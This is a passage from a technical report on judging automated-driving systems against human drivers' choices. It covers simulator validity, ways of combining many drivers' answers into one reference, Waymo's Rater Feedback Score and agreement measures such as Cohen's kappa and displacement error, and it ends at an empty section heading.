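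The researchers had asked participants to keep to the 60 km/h speed limit, obey the lights and avoid collisions, but drivers exceeded the limit in 28 of the 55 normal runs, and in 7 of them by more than 10 km/h. In 38 runs they passed a yellow light, and 2 runs ended in critical situations that the researchers counted as collisions. The text also mentions drivers who passed a red light, but the tally of violations contains none. Drivers broke the speed limit in 56% of the energy-saving runs, which the paper's conclusion wrongly reports as 56% of drivers. Each person drove at most three normal runs, so the 28 with speeding could have come from as few as ten people.

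The trajectories fell into four main groups. In three of them, drivers stopped at one of the lights, and in the fourth they caught a green wave. Testers could turn such groups into a reference profile, but Ajanovic and colleagues used the runs to compare performance. Their software completed the street in 57.5 seconds and used 416 kilojoules of energy, while the average normal run took 106 seconds and used 815 kilojoules. The fastest person took 60 seconds, and the most economical run used 511 kilojoules.

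In the energy-saving session, the averages improved to 82 seconds and 671 kilojoules. Ajanovic and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to the instruction or to practice. Practice is a problem when comparing decisions because, by the sixth run, a participant may have learned when each light changes, which a driver on a real street usually doesn't know. To learn what people would do in the scene, testers should therefore give most weight to each participant's first run.

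The last part of the study took place on an empty test track in Sweden. A robot in a Volvo S90 operated the steering wheel and pedals to repeat the human and automated drives from the simulations. The track had room for 550 metres of the street, including the first two lights. Eight passengers rode in the car for two human drives and one automated drive and rated each from 1 to 5.

| Drive | Comfort | Safety |
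|---|---|---|
| Human, first | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| Human, second | 3.13 | 3.25 |
| Automated | 3.63 | 3.88 |

The first human drive included a sudden stop at the second light, which explains its low ratings. The automated drive scored only about half a point higher than the other human drive, and Ajanovic and colleagues acknowledge that eight passengers are too few for a general conclusion. They describe the study as a proof of concept based on a single scenario. They also suggest that linking several simulators could extend the method to scenes with more interaction between road users.

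### Do people drive in a simulator as they do on the road?

Two collisions in 55 runs is about one every 20 to 30 kilometres. Ajanovic and colleagues say this is orders of magnitude more than in everyday traffic, which they explain by the many easier situations in everyday driving. Another possible explanation is that people drive differently when nobody can get hurt. *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes* gives this as a reason for experimenting on real roads, where drivers face a genuine risk of an accident.

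It is hard to predict which way the lack of danger will change people's decisions. Somebody with nothing to lose might overtake the van to see whether it works, while somebody who knows that a researcher is watching might stay behind it. Better equipment can't entirely solve this problem. Markkula, Romano and colleagues (2018) point out in *Using Driver Control Models to Understand and Evaluate Behavioral Validity* that drivers always know they are not in a real vehicle.

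Researchers say a simulator has *absolute validity* if a measure of driving has the same value in the simulator as on the road, and *relative validity* if the values differ but show the same pattern. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 14 of 20 drivers follow the van on the road but only 11 of 20 do so in the simulator. A tester could use the simulator to find the most common choice, which is to follow in both cases, but not to estimate how many drivers would overtake on the road.

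Wynne, Beanland and Salmon (2019) reviewed 44 studies that compared simulated driving with driving on the road. About half of the studies found absolute or relative validity, while a third produced non-valid results. More realistic simulators were not consistently more valid. The studies typically measured speed, lane position and number of errors, so even the favourable ones provide only indirect evidence about how drivers choose between manoeuvres.

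*A validation study of driving errors using a driving simulator* compared 47 drivers from Western Australia on the road and in a simulator, and found no statistically significant difference in whether they obeyed traffic lights and stop signs or in their speed at intersections. This is encouraging, but most people stop at red lights anyway, so a difference would be hard to detect. The decision whether to overtake the van is less clear-cut, and a small change in how people judge distance or risk could reverse it.

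*Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* (2020), however, found little relation between drivers' results in simulators and their errors on the road. Thirty experienced drivers took a road test with an expert assessor and also drove two simulators, with seven scenarios in each. Results from the two simulators largely matched each other. One reason they did not match the road test may be that driving involves several separate skills. Even on the road, drivers who made many errors of one kind did not tend to make many of another. If so, a simulator that works well for testing how people respond to traffic lights may still be unsuitable for testing how they overtake.

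Markkula and colleagues had eight professional test drivers from Jaguar Land Rover change lanes and drive a slalom on snow and ice, both on a track in Sweden and in a simulator in Leeds. According to the researchers, a simulator may force drivers to steer differently to keep the car on the same path, change the path itself, or make drivers perform the task worse. In the slalom, steering varied significantly between the real car and three versions of the simulator. Such differences hardly matter for comparing decisions, because a driver who steers harder but still overtakes has made the same choice. The experiment could not show whether the simulator changed people's choices, because the researchers had told the drivers which manoeuvre to perform.

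A simulator may be called validated without a test of whether people make the same decisions in it as on the road, so it helps to check what the validation covered. *Lane departure on combined curves* cites three tests of the simulator at Tongji University. At least 75% of participants had to feel no simulator sickness, stop within 2 metres of the stop line and judge the size of traffic signs correctly. A simulator could pass all three tests even if people in it overtook twice as often as on the road. *Tracking risk-taking behind the wheel*, a pilot study in a truck simulator, offers a more relevant check because it compares simulator driving with drivers' real history of traffic violations. The difference between drivers' highest and lowest speeds showed the expected relationship with that history, so at least some personal habits seem to carry over to the simulator.

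*Validation of a driver model for energy consumption simulations of road vehicles* (2026) states that no simulator, however sophisticated, makes drivers behave exactly as they would in identical real traffic. It therefore also uses data from trucks on real roads. Testers can similarly check simulator drivers' decisions against the logs they already have. Suppose that in each of 100 rebuilt scenes, 70% of the simulator drivers follow the vehicle ahead. If they choose as people do on the road, about 70 of the 100 recorded drivers should have followed as well. If only 45 did, the simulator or the choice of participants has probably distorted the result.

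### What people say and what they do

Asking people what they would do is cheaper than putting them in a simulator, but they may choose differently when they are actually driving. *DriveAgent-R1* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough comparison. Three licensed drivers looked at a camera view and picked an action for each of the next four 2-second steps. Each action combined a speed (accelerate, keep speed, decelerate or stop) with a direction (straight, left or right). On average, they scored 49.29% against the recorded driver's actions in a collection of difficult scenes and 48.24% in scenes from nuScenes, even with partial credit for answers more cautious than the recorded action.

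The three drivers were different people from those in the recordings, and they had to choose actions several seconds ahead without seeing how the traffic developed. The recorded actions also came from automatic labels, some of which may have been wrong. The mismatch between stated and recorded actions therefore doesn't show that people act against their own stated choices half the time. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to ask drivers about scenes that the same drivers later face on the road or in a simulator.

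GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, scored 47.19% on the difficult scenes without extra visual tools, only 2 percentage points below the human score. Without the human score, a tester could mistake this result for a failure. A tester who compares a system with a single recorded driver should therefore also find out how well other people match that driver.

### Who the drivers are

The volunteers in the Sarajevo study were 23 men and 5 women with an average age of 28.5. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) recruited 24 people aged 23 to 36 from the students and researchers of one Dutch university, and warns that the results may not generalise. Video studies can reach more people but have similar problems. The 232 participants in *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), which examined how people react to an automated car's explanations, came from across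 the United States. Their average age was 23.6, and 73.7% were women. Some came from a pool of university students who are rewarded for taking part in research.

An unrepresentative sample matters more when the choice varies more between groups. Suppose 40% of drivers under 35 would overtake the van but only 10% of older drivers would, and the two groups are equally common on the road. The true share is then 25%, but a study of students would find 40%. Adding more students would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Researchers can give underrepresented groups more weight in the calculation, but only if they have recruited some people from those groups.

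Datasets of real driving are also biased by who took part. *DriveAction* relied on what its researchers call internal test users of Li Auto's cars, who may know the cars better than ordinary owners and drive them more attentively. Silent comparison in customers' cars covers a wider range of people, but only those who drive that make. Driving habits also differ between places, so drivers in Chinese cities may not be a good reference for a system that will operate in Boston. Professional drivers also vary in experience. All eight test drivers in the study by Markkula and colleagues had driven on snow and ice, but two had done so for only one winter, while four had done so for between 15 and 30.

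## How are many drivers' choices combined into one reference?

Drivers who face the same scene rarely all choose the same manoeuvre, so testers need a rule for combining their answers. Suppose another 20 drivers are more divided about the van scene than the first group: 11 follow, 7 overtake now and 2 stop. (These and all later figures for the van scene are invented.) The system under test overtakes, and whether it passes the test depends on the rule.

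### Four references from the same answers

The simplest reference is the majority choice, which here is to follow. The system overtook, so it fails. A system that stopped would also fail, although more than three times as many drivers overtook as stopped. The result also depends on very few drivers. If three who followed had overtaken instead, overtaking would have been the most common choice and the system would have passed.

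Testers can instead keep the full distribution and score each choice by its share of the answers, so overtaking scores 0.35. The highest possible score in this scene is 0.55, and dividing 0.35 by that maximum gives overtaking a relative score of 0.64.

A third option is to accept every choice above a threshold. At a threshold of 20% of drivers, following and overtaking both count as full matches but stopping does not, while at 40% only following counts. Twenty answers are too few to show whether overtaking passes either threshold, because a 95% confidence interval for the share of all drivers who would overtake runs from about 18% to 57%. Popularity is also a poor test of whether a choice is acceptable. Drivers broke the speed limit in about half of the normal runs in the Sarajevo study by Ajanovic and colleagues, so speeding would easily pass a 20% threshold. Testers can rule out illegal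 and dangerous options before counting choices. They can also ask people what they would accept, since some drivers who followed may not object to overtaking.

Finally, testers can build separate profiles for cautious and assertive drivers. They should sort the drivers by their behaviour in other scenes, because sorting them by whether they overtook the van would be circular. Suppose 12 of the 20 drivers are cautious, and 9 of them follow the van, 1 overtakes and 2 stop. Of the 8 assertive drivers, 2 follow and 6 overtake. The system, which overtakes, then agrees with 75% of the assertive drivers but only 8% of the cautious ones.

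| Reference | Follow | Overtake | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full distribution | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Choices of at least 20% of drivers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cautious drivers | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Assertive drivers | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

Separate profiles can reveal inconsistent driving. A system might overtake the van like an assertive driver and then brake for a distant pedestrian like a cautious one. Each choice agrees with a large group, but perhaps no single person drives like that. However, each profile is based on fewer people. It makes sense to store each person's answers, because testers can calculate all of these references from them but can't recover them from a majority label.

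### Why the average of two safe paths can be unsafe

If the answers are paths rather than manoeuvres, an obvious way to combine them is to average the positions at each moment. In the van scene, this causes a crash. One driver brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared to the van's speed and stays behind it. Another holds 12 metres per second and moves 3 metres to the right, into the oncoming lane. After 4 seconds, the first has travelled 27 metres and the second 48, while the van's rear is 40 metres from where the ego vehicle's front started. The averaged path is then 37.5 metres forward and 1.5 metres to the right, which puts the ego vehicle 2.5 metres behind the van, moving faster than it and not far enough over to pass.

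The average path is then at 37.5 metres, 2.5 metres behind the van and gaining on it at 3.5 metres per second. It is also 1.5 metres to the right, which isn't far enough to clear the van because both vehicles are about 2 metres wide. The ego vehicle hits the van's rear corner after about 4.7 seconds, although neither driver came close to hitting it.

In *Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) averaged 16 paths per scene from each of three driving models and scored the results against human ratings, on a scale that ends at 10. The averages scored 7.28, 7.25 and 7.55, while the single paths that the models would normally have produced scored 7.56, 7.54 and 7.81. Choosing the path most similar to the others, instead of averaging, lowered the score by only about 0.1 points. The paths came from models rather than drivers, so averaging human paths may lower scores by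 more or less than this.

Taking a majority vote at every moment causes a different problem: it can keep the reference waiting too long at a stop sign. Drivers set off at different times, so at almost any moment most of those still waiting go on waiting. Bao and colleagues suspect that this explains a fault in the three models, which normally pick the most likely next step each time. In 82 scenes where the ego vehicle was stationary and human raters preferred a path in which it set off, the models failed to set off in 41% to 84% of cases. Testers can avoid both problems by letting people vote on the whole manoeuvre and, if they need a path, using one that somebody drove.

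### From pairs to a ranking

People may find it easier to say which of two drives is better than to give each a mark. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns such answers into a ranking. It assigns each drive *i* a positive strength *s*ᵢ and assumes that

P(a person prefers *i* to *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

Suppose 12 of 20 people prefer following the van to overtaking it, and 16 of 20 prefer overtaking to stopping. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so we can give stopping a strength of 1. Overtaking then has a strength of 4, because 4 / (4 + 1) is 16 out of 20, and following has a strength of 6, because 6 / (6 + 4) is 12 out of 20. The model also predicts that 6 / (6 + 1), or 86%, would prefer following to stopping, although nobody compared those two.

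Once people have compared every pair, the answers seldom fit one set of strengths exactly. Software then looks for the strengths that make the observed answers most probable. It starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces each strength with

*s*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ / Σⱼ [*n*ᵢⱼ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)],

where *W*ᵢ is the number of comparisons that drive *i* won and *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of people who compared *i* with *j*. Overtaking won 8 + 16 = 24 comparisons, so the formula gives 24 / (20/10 + 20/5) = 4. The value no longer changes, which means that the search is over.

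The ranking is only relative, so one of the three drives would come first even if all three were dangerous. The model also puts everyone's preferences on a single scale, so if cautious and assertive drivers rank the options differently, it produces a compromise that may suit neither group.

### How much do the raters disagree?

A reference that contains only the winning answer hides how close the vote was. One simple measure is the probability that two different drivers from the group made the same choice. For the 20 drivers in the van scene, it is

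(11 × 10 + 7 × 6 + 2 × 1) / (20 × 19) = 0.41.

The earlier group, in which 14 followed, 5 overtook and 1 stopped, scores 0.53. The divided group's score means that a typical driver in it agrees with only 41% of the others. The overtaking system's choice matches 35% of the group, which is not much lower.

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) measures agreement on a choice between two drives by dividing the difference between the two vote counts by the total number of votes. The result is 0 for an even split, 0.2 for 12 votes against 8, and 1 for a unanimous vote. This measure overstates agreement in small groups. If 14 people each voted by tossing a coin, it would still average about 0.21.

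Neither measure shows why people disagree. They may value caution differently, the video may be unclear, or some may not be paying attention. Testers can show raters a few scenes twice, because someone who changes their answer probably has no firm preference. Testers can also ask raters for their reasons, as Helou and colleagues recommend for future datasets. A useful report includes the number of raters, the votes for each scene, and separate system scores for scenes where raters agreed and scenes where they disagreed.

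### The Reasonable Crowd

Helou and colleagues, most of them at Motional, wanted to know whether a set of written rules could predict which driving people find reasonable. They used 576 drives through 92 scenarios, all in simulated rather than recorded traffic. The weather was always sunny, there were no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users did not react to the ego vehicle.

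Sixty-five people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, watched videos of two drives through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable one. To qualify, they had to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test with easy pairs. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair. More than 90% of them agreed on 45% of the pairs, while at most 60% agreed on another 11%. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to score every drive and labelled the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the better one.

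Experts had written a *rulebook* without seeing the annotators' answers. It ranks 14 driving rules by importance, with avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users at the top. Two drives are compared by the most important rule that each one broke. The better drive is the one that broke the less important rule or, if both broke the same rule, the one with the milder violation. The rulebook left 118 pairs undecided, mostly because the two drives broke rules that are not ranked against each other. For these pairs, the researchers added a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that software derived from the annotators' answers. They compared this combination with models learned entirely from the answers, using the same 14 rules.

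| Method | All pairs | Most divided pairs | Most agreed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of violations) | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |

The median annotator agreed with the labels 84.1% of the time, so the hand-written rulebook came within 6 percentage points of a typical person. The annotators had a slight advantage because their answers helped determine the labels. The low scores on the most divided pairs do not necessarily reflect errors, since almost as many people preferred the other drive.

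Two pairs of drives show how each approach can fail. In the first pair, one drive hit a pedestrian and the other hit a vehicle. The random forest and the logistic regression both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, although 29 of 34 annotators had chosen the other drive. This error can't happen with the rulebook, because nothing outweighs its top rule. In the second pair, one drive passed far too close to a vehicle on its right, and the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the second drive, but the rulebook ranked it lower, because even a minor violation of a more important rule counts for more than a major violation of a less important one. A reference based entirely on people's answers may therefore need a few fixed safety rules, and one made only of ranked rules needs some allowance for trivial violations.

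### Waymo's rated paths

WOD-E2E uses real traffic and asks trained labellers for scores instead of choices between pairs. Xu and colleagues released it in 2025 and presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. It has 2,037 rare-event segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing, in 11 categories such as intersections, cyclists and debris on the road. Waymo's public challenge page for the dataset, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives the share of such events in daily driving as less than 0.003%. The paper's figure of 0.03% fits its own count, in which automatic filters kept 6,888 of 6.39 million miles and human reviewers kept about 30% of those.

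In each segment, a labeller first looks for the moment when the critical event becomes visible and the vehicle has just begun to respond. Xu and colleagues chose this moment to avoid bias from the vehicle's earlier motion. But the system receives the last 4 seconds of that motion, which may reveal the decision.

Software then generates up to 64 possible paths for the next 5 seconds, sorts them by decision and narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The labellers pick three, including at least one good path and others showing different and possibly worse behaviour. Each path starts with 10 points. Xu and colleagues deduct 2 points for a major fault, involving safety, the law or reaction time, and 1 for a minor fault, such as unnecessary braking or slow progress. Labellers can deduct more if several faults combine. The best path in every scene has at least 6 points.

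Labellers see the whole 20-second segment, including what the other road users did after the critical moment. This helps them spot a path that would have led to a collision, but they also judge with hindsight. If the van in the example later swung out around the cyclist, labellers would presumably mark down the overtake, even if it was reasonable given what the driver knew at the time. The other road users also stay on their recorded paths, as in log replay.

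The dataset resembles a set of acceptable choices with a grade for each, but it does not show how many people would make each choice. Xu and colleagues also do not report how many people rated each path or how often the raters agreed, so a path with 8 points may be one that every rater found slightly flawed or one that they disagreed about.

### The Rater Feedback Score

The Rater Feedback Score compares a system's path with the three rated ones. It checks the positions after 3 and 5 seconds. For a rated path with *s* points, the system earns

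*s* × 0.1^max(*m* − 1, 0), where *m* = max(Δ_lng / τ_lng, Δ_lat / τ_lat).

Here Δ_lng and Δ_lat are the distances between the two paths along the road and across it, and τ_lng and τ_lat are the tolerances. The tolerances are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre across it after 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after 5 seconds. These values apply to rated paths that start at 11 metres per second or more. At lower starting speeds the tolerances shrink steadily, reaching half these values below 1.4 metres per second. The system earns the full *s* points inside the rectangle defined by the tolerances, which Xu and colleagues call the *trust region*. Outside it, the points fall quickly, to a tenth of *s* at twice the tolerance.

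The scene's score is the average of the results at 3 and 5 seconds, but never less than 4. The overall score is found by averaging the scene scores within each category and then averaging the 11 category scores, so a scene in a small category counts for more than one in a large category.

Suppose the labellers give 10 points for following the van and 6 for overtaking it. A system follows the van but brakes harder than in the rated path, so it is 4.8 metres behind the rated position after 3 seconds and 9 metres behind after 5. It scores 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3 at 3 seconds and 10 × 0.1^0.25 = 5.6 at 5 seconds, an average of 6.0. A system that reproduces the rated overtake exactly also scores 6. The same score can therefore result from a good decision with different braking or from a worse decision.

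The path that averaged following and overtaking, and hit the van, would earn about 1.5 points without the floor but scores 4 with it. A sensible path far from all three rated ones also scores 4, so a crash can score the same as an option the labellers left out. The floor also makes results look better than they are, because a score of 8 out of 10 is only two thirds of the way from the worst possible score to the best.

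Waymo's descriptions differ on what happens when trust regions overlap. In the paper, the system gets the highest score that any of the three rated paths would give it. On Waymo's challenge page, and in *NTR* (2026), which describes a driving system tested on the dataset, the score is based on the closest rated path. Suppose two rated paths have 10 and 5 points and are 3 metres apart after 3 seconds and 5 metres apart after 5 seconds. A system that exactly follows the lower-rated path scores 10 under the first rule and 5 under the second.

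To check the Rater Feedback Score, Xu and colleagues made a simulated ego vehicle follow fixed paths while the other road users reacted. They measured collisions, departures from the road and progress, among other things. The path with the best Rater Feedback Score was also the best by these measures in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for average displacement error, the average distance from a reference path. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect what happens in traffic, at least in a simulator, but the ego vehicle never made a new decision along the way.

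### Results since 2025

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) won Waymo's 2025 challenge with a score of 7.99 on the hidden test scenes. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, there was no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboard stayed open. *RAP* (2025) reached 8.04 and *DriveMA* 8.079. Seo and Joa report the highest score here, 8.135, in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). They took an existing driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, and adjusted how strongly the reasoning influences the path. In November 2026, Sun, Li and colleagues reported 8.110 in *GGDriver* for a much simpler system that uses no language model. Its score is 0.025 points below Seo and Joa's, which is equivalent to one minor fault in every 40 scenes.

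Rowe and colleagues found that the recorded drives score only 8.13 on the validation scenes. The test scenes seem to be harder, since an earlier version of Poutine scored 8.12 on the validation scenes but 7.91 on the test scenes. Waymo's software also drove in some of the recordings, so 8.13 isn't a purely human score. For these reasons, the score doesn't show that the best systems now drive as well as the people in the recordings.

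The overall score also doesn't show where a system is weak. Sun and colleagues' system scored 8.77 in construction zones but 7.85 around cyclists. On the scenes that Waymo hand-picked as especially challenging, the better of the two *DriveMA* models scored 7.25.

Staying close to the recorded path does not guarantee a good score. Across 19 leaderboard entries, Xu and colleagues found only a mild link between the Rater Feedback Score and average displacement error. Bao and colleagues reduced that error by about 15% in three models by choosing better among the paths each model generated, but on the rated validation scenes the score fell slightly for two models and rose by 0.09 for the third. Staying inside a trust region isn't enough either, because the rated path may itself be poor. Among the systems that *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) compares on validation scenes, RAP was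 inside a trust region most often, in 70.7% of scenes, but scored 7.91, below the new system's 7.96.

Several developers have trained their systems on the score. Rowe and colleagues used it as a reward on the rated validation scenes, *RAP* fine-tuned its model with Waymo's official scoring program, and Sun and colleagues trained the path-ranking part of their system to predict it. Such training may teach a system to satisfy the raters without improving aspects of its driving that the score does not measure. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, found this problem with the *NAVSIM* score. After training, some systems scored higher but kept to the correct direction of travel less often.

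Human ratings are also scarce, with fewer than 500 rated scenes available to developers. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI model that handles images and text to choose the best of 12 paths in each training scene. They then trained a driving model to prefer that path to the other 11, using a formula based on the Bradley-Terry model. The driving model's Rater Feedback Score, which still came from human ratings of separate scenes, rose by 11.94%.

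## How is agreement measured?

As a formula, the agreement rate is

p₀ = number of matching scenes / number of scenes.

Systems that drive very differently can have the same agreement rate. Suppose the reference decision is to brake in 30 of 200 scenes. System A never brakes. System B fails to brake in 15 of those 30 scenes and brakes needlessly in 15 others. System C brakes in all 30 but also brakes needlessly in 30 others. Each system differs from the reference in 30 scenes, so all three agree with it 85% of the time.

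### Correcting for chance

System A reaches 85% only because braking is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement. *X-Blocks* (2026), which studies how automated vehicles can explain their actions, uses it to compare a model's labels with those of human annotators. The formula is

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₑ is the agreement that would result if the system and the reference each chose at random but kept their usual frequencies. System B and the reference both brake in 15% of scenes. By chance, both would brake in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of scenes and neither would brake in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, so pₑ is 0.745. B's kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.41.

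| System | Braking matched | Braking missed | Needless braking | Agreement rate | pₑ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 0 | 85% | 0.85 | 0 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 15 | 85% | 0.745 | 0.41 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 30 | 85% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Kappa shows that A has learned nothing about when to brake, but it doesn't distinguish missing a hazard from braking for no reason. If we swap C's decisions with the drivers', so that drivers brake in 60 scenes and the system brakes in only 30 of those, kappa is still 0.58, even though the system now misses half of the scenes that call for braking.

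Kappa also depends on how common braking is in the test. Suppose a system brakes in 90% of the scenes that call for it and in 10% of the others. Its agreement rate is 90% whatever the mix of scenes. If 100 of 200 scenes call for braking, its kappa is 0.80, but if only 10 do, its kappa is 0.43. Kappas from test sets with different mixes are therefore not comparable. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* cites an article on this problem called "High agreement but low kappa".

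### Counting errors by type and severity

A table of errors avoids reducing agreement to one number. Suppose testers simulate what would have happened after each of the 30 mismatches and get these results, which are again invented.

| System | Missed braking, collision | Missed braking, no collision | Needless hard braking with a car close behind | Other needless braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
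| B | 3 | 12 | 2 | 13 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |

System B brakes in half of the scenes that call for it, but it misses three of the four in which not braking leads to a collision. Its agreement rate and kappa would be the same if it had braked in all four and instead missed three scenes where not braking was harmless. System C avoids those collisions but annoys its passengers and sometimes risks being hit from behind. With only four dangerous scenes, the difference between three misses and none is a very uncertain estimate of how the systems compare on the road.

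Some testers weight disagreements by severity. Zheng and colleagues give 0.5 points for a speed choice one step more cautious than the recorded driver's and 0.2 points for a choice two steps more cautious. If needless braking earned half a point in the 200 scenes, A would stay at 85%, B would rise to 88.75% and C to 92.5%. That order seems sensible, but it depends on the tester's opinion of how bad needless braking is. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, a car that stops where the driver kept a steady speed still earns 0.2 points.

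### How options and time windows change the score

The more options there are, the less likely a system is to match the driver by chance. Picking at random between braking and not braking matches half the time, while picking at random among Zheng and colleagues' 12 combinations of speed and direction matches about 8% of the time. In the van scene, if a tester merged "follow" and "stop" into "stay behind", a system that stopped completely where the driver followed would count as agreeing. Splitting "follow" into "follow closely" and "follow at a distance" would create disagreements between drivers who made the same decision.

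Measured agreement also depends on where the boundaries between the options are drawn. *NAVSIM* gives a left or right command when the point 20 metres ahead on the planned route is more than 2 metres to that side. *PlanContext* (2026), a benchmark for driving decisions, notes that the same command can cover a turn, a lane change or a sharp bend, and that some lane changes get neither command. If testers used such labels as the reference, a system that only moved one lane to the left could match a driver who turned left.

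The way options are presented can change the result, even when the options stay the same. In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) turned 500 recorded scenes into multiple-choice questions. One of the paths in each question was the closest available match to what the recorded vehicle did next. An AI model that handles images and text picked that path in 28.1% of scenes when it saw the paths from the start, and in 56.6% when it had to commit to a decision before seeing them. Adding more paths, or more similar ones, made the questions harder.

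Comparing decisions second by second can also penalise a system for making the right decision slightly early. Suppose that in an invented one-minute recording, a driver changes lane during seconds 31 to 34, and the system proposes the same lane change during seconds 28 to 31. The two agree in 54 of 60 seconds, or 90%, while a system that never changes lane agrees with the driver in 56 seconds, or 93%. If a tester instead looks for the same manoeuvre within 5 seconds, the first system matches the lane change and the second misses it. But the window can't be too wide, because a system that pulls out 5 seconds before the driver may be pulling out in front of a car that the driver waited for.

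### Measuring the distance between paths

When the system produces a path, testers often measure how far it is from the recorded one. If the system's position at moment t is x_t and the driver's is y_t, the *average displacement error* (ADE) over T moments and the *final displacement error* (FDE) are

ADE = (1/T) × Σ |x_t − y_t| and FDE = |x_T − y_T|.

In the van scene, suppose the recorded driver brakes at once and is 10.25, 17, 22 and 27 metres along the road after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. A system that brakes equally hard but starts one second later is at 12, 22.25, 29 and 34 metres. The gaps are 1.75, 5.25, 7 and 7 metres, so the ADE is 5.25 metres and the FDE is 7. Both the driver and the system follow the van without hitting it. Another system copies the driver's speed exactly but drifts to the right by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 1.5 metres, until it straddles the centre line with a car approaching.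 Its ADE is only 1.1 metres, so it scores almost five times better on this measure than the system that brakes late, even though it risks a head-on collision.

ADE also depends on the length of the window. The late-braking system has an ADE of 3.5 metres over 2 seconds, 5.25 over 4 and about 6.1 over 8, although its driving is the same in each case. ADEs are therefore comparable only if they cover the same length of time. Ratings can allow for some differences in execution, as the Rater Feedback Score does with its tolerances.

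A single recorded path is also a poor reference when several paths would be reasonable. For this reason, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, consider ADE of limited use for judging realism. One remedy is minADE, which scores only the model's closest path to the recorded one out of several attempts. A model that produces both a following path and an overtaking path then scores well whichever the driver chose, even though a car has to pick one. If the scene has several road users, their closest paths may come from different attempts and collide with one another. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a joint version that scores all road users' paths together.

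### Comparing overall habits

Testers can also ask whether a system makes each choice as often as people do, without matching individual scenes. If drivers choose option i with frequency pᵢ and the system does so with frequency qᵢ, one simple measure of the difference is

D = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

D is 0 when the system and the reference choose each option equally often, and 1 when the system never chooses any option that the reference chooses. In the 200 scenes, B brakes exactly as often as the reference, so its D is 0, although half of its braking is in the wrong scenes. D also doesn't distinguish braking too rarely from braking too often. A never brakes and C brakes in 30% of the scenes, compared with 15% for the reference, but both have a D of 0.15.

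Comparing how often the system and human drivers make each choice is still useful, because it can reveal habits that are not apparent in individual scenes. If 35% of drivers would overtake in each of 100 similar scenes, a system that always follows the vehicle ahead agrees with the majority every time. Comparing frequencies shows that it never overtakes, which may frustrate drivers behind it.

### Comparing the score with agreement between people

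Judging whether 85% agreement between a system and human drivers is good requires knowing how often drivers agree with each other. If two drivers make the same braking decision in 86% of the scenes, a system at 85% matches a driver about as well as another driver would. If they agree in 98%, the system is making many choices that people wouldn't.

*Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with judgements about traffic scenes. Two people agreed strongly on whether there was a stop sign (kappa 0.927), less on how dense the traffic was (0.688) and much less on how good the visibility was (0.325). The study then scored them and an AI model with F1, which is

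F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

For stop signs, the model scored about 0.8 and the human raters 0.964. For traffic density, the model scored between 0.531 and 0.577, while the human raters scored only 0.663 against each other. The model was therefore closer to the human level on traffic density, even though its stop-sign score was higher.

Testers have to calculate agreement in the same way for the system and the human drivers. In the divided group, 11 of 20 drivers followed the van, and pairs of drivers agreed only 41% of the time. If a tester compares the system with the majority but the drivers with one another, a system that follows the van scores 100% and the drivers score 41%. Comparing the system with each driver in turn is fairer and gives it 55%. This is still above 41% because always making the most popular choice produces the most agreement with a varied group.

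With more than two raters, testers can use Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha can also account for how far apart two ratings are on a scale. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) used alpha when three people judged whether an automatic emergency brake had been right to act. It treats values above 0.80 as strong agreement and values from 0.67 to 0.80 as acceptable. All three gave the same rating for more than two-thirds of the activations. They saw only moving boxes from above, and the study suggests that a driver's view might have helped them agree. Low agreement between people can therefore be a fault of the test, in which case a system shouldn't get credit for agreeing with people only as often as they agree with each other.

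### Published agreement rates

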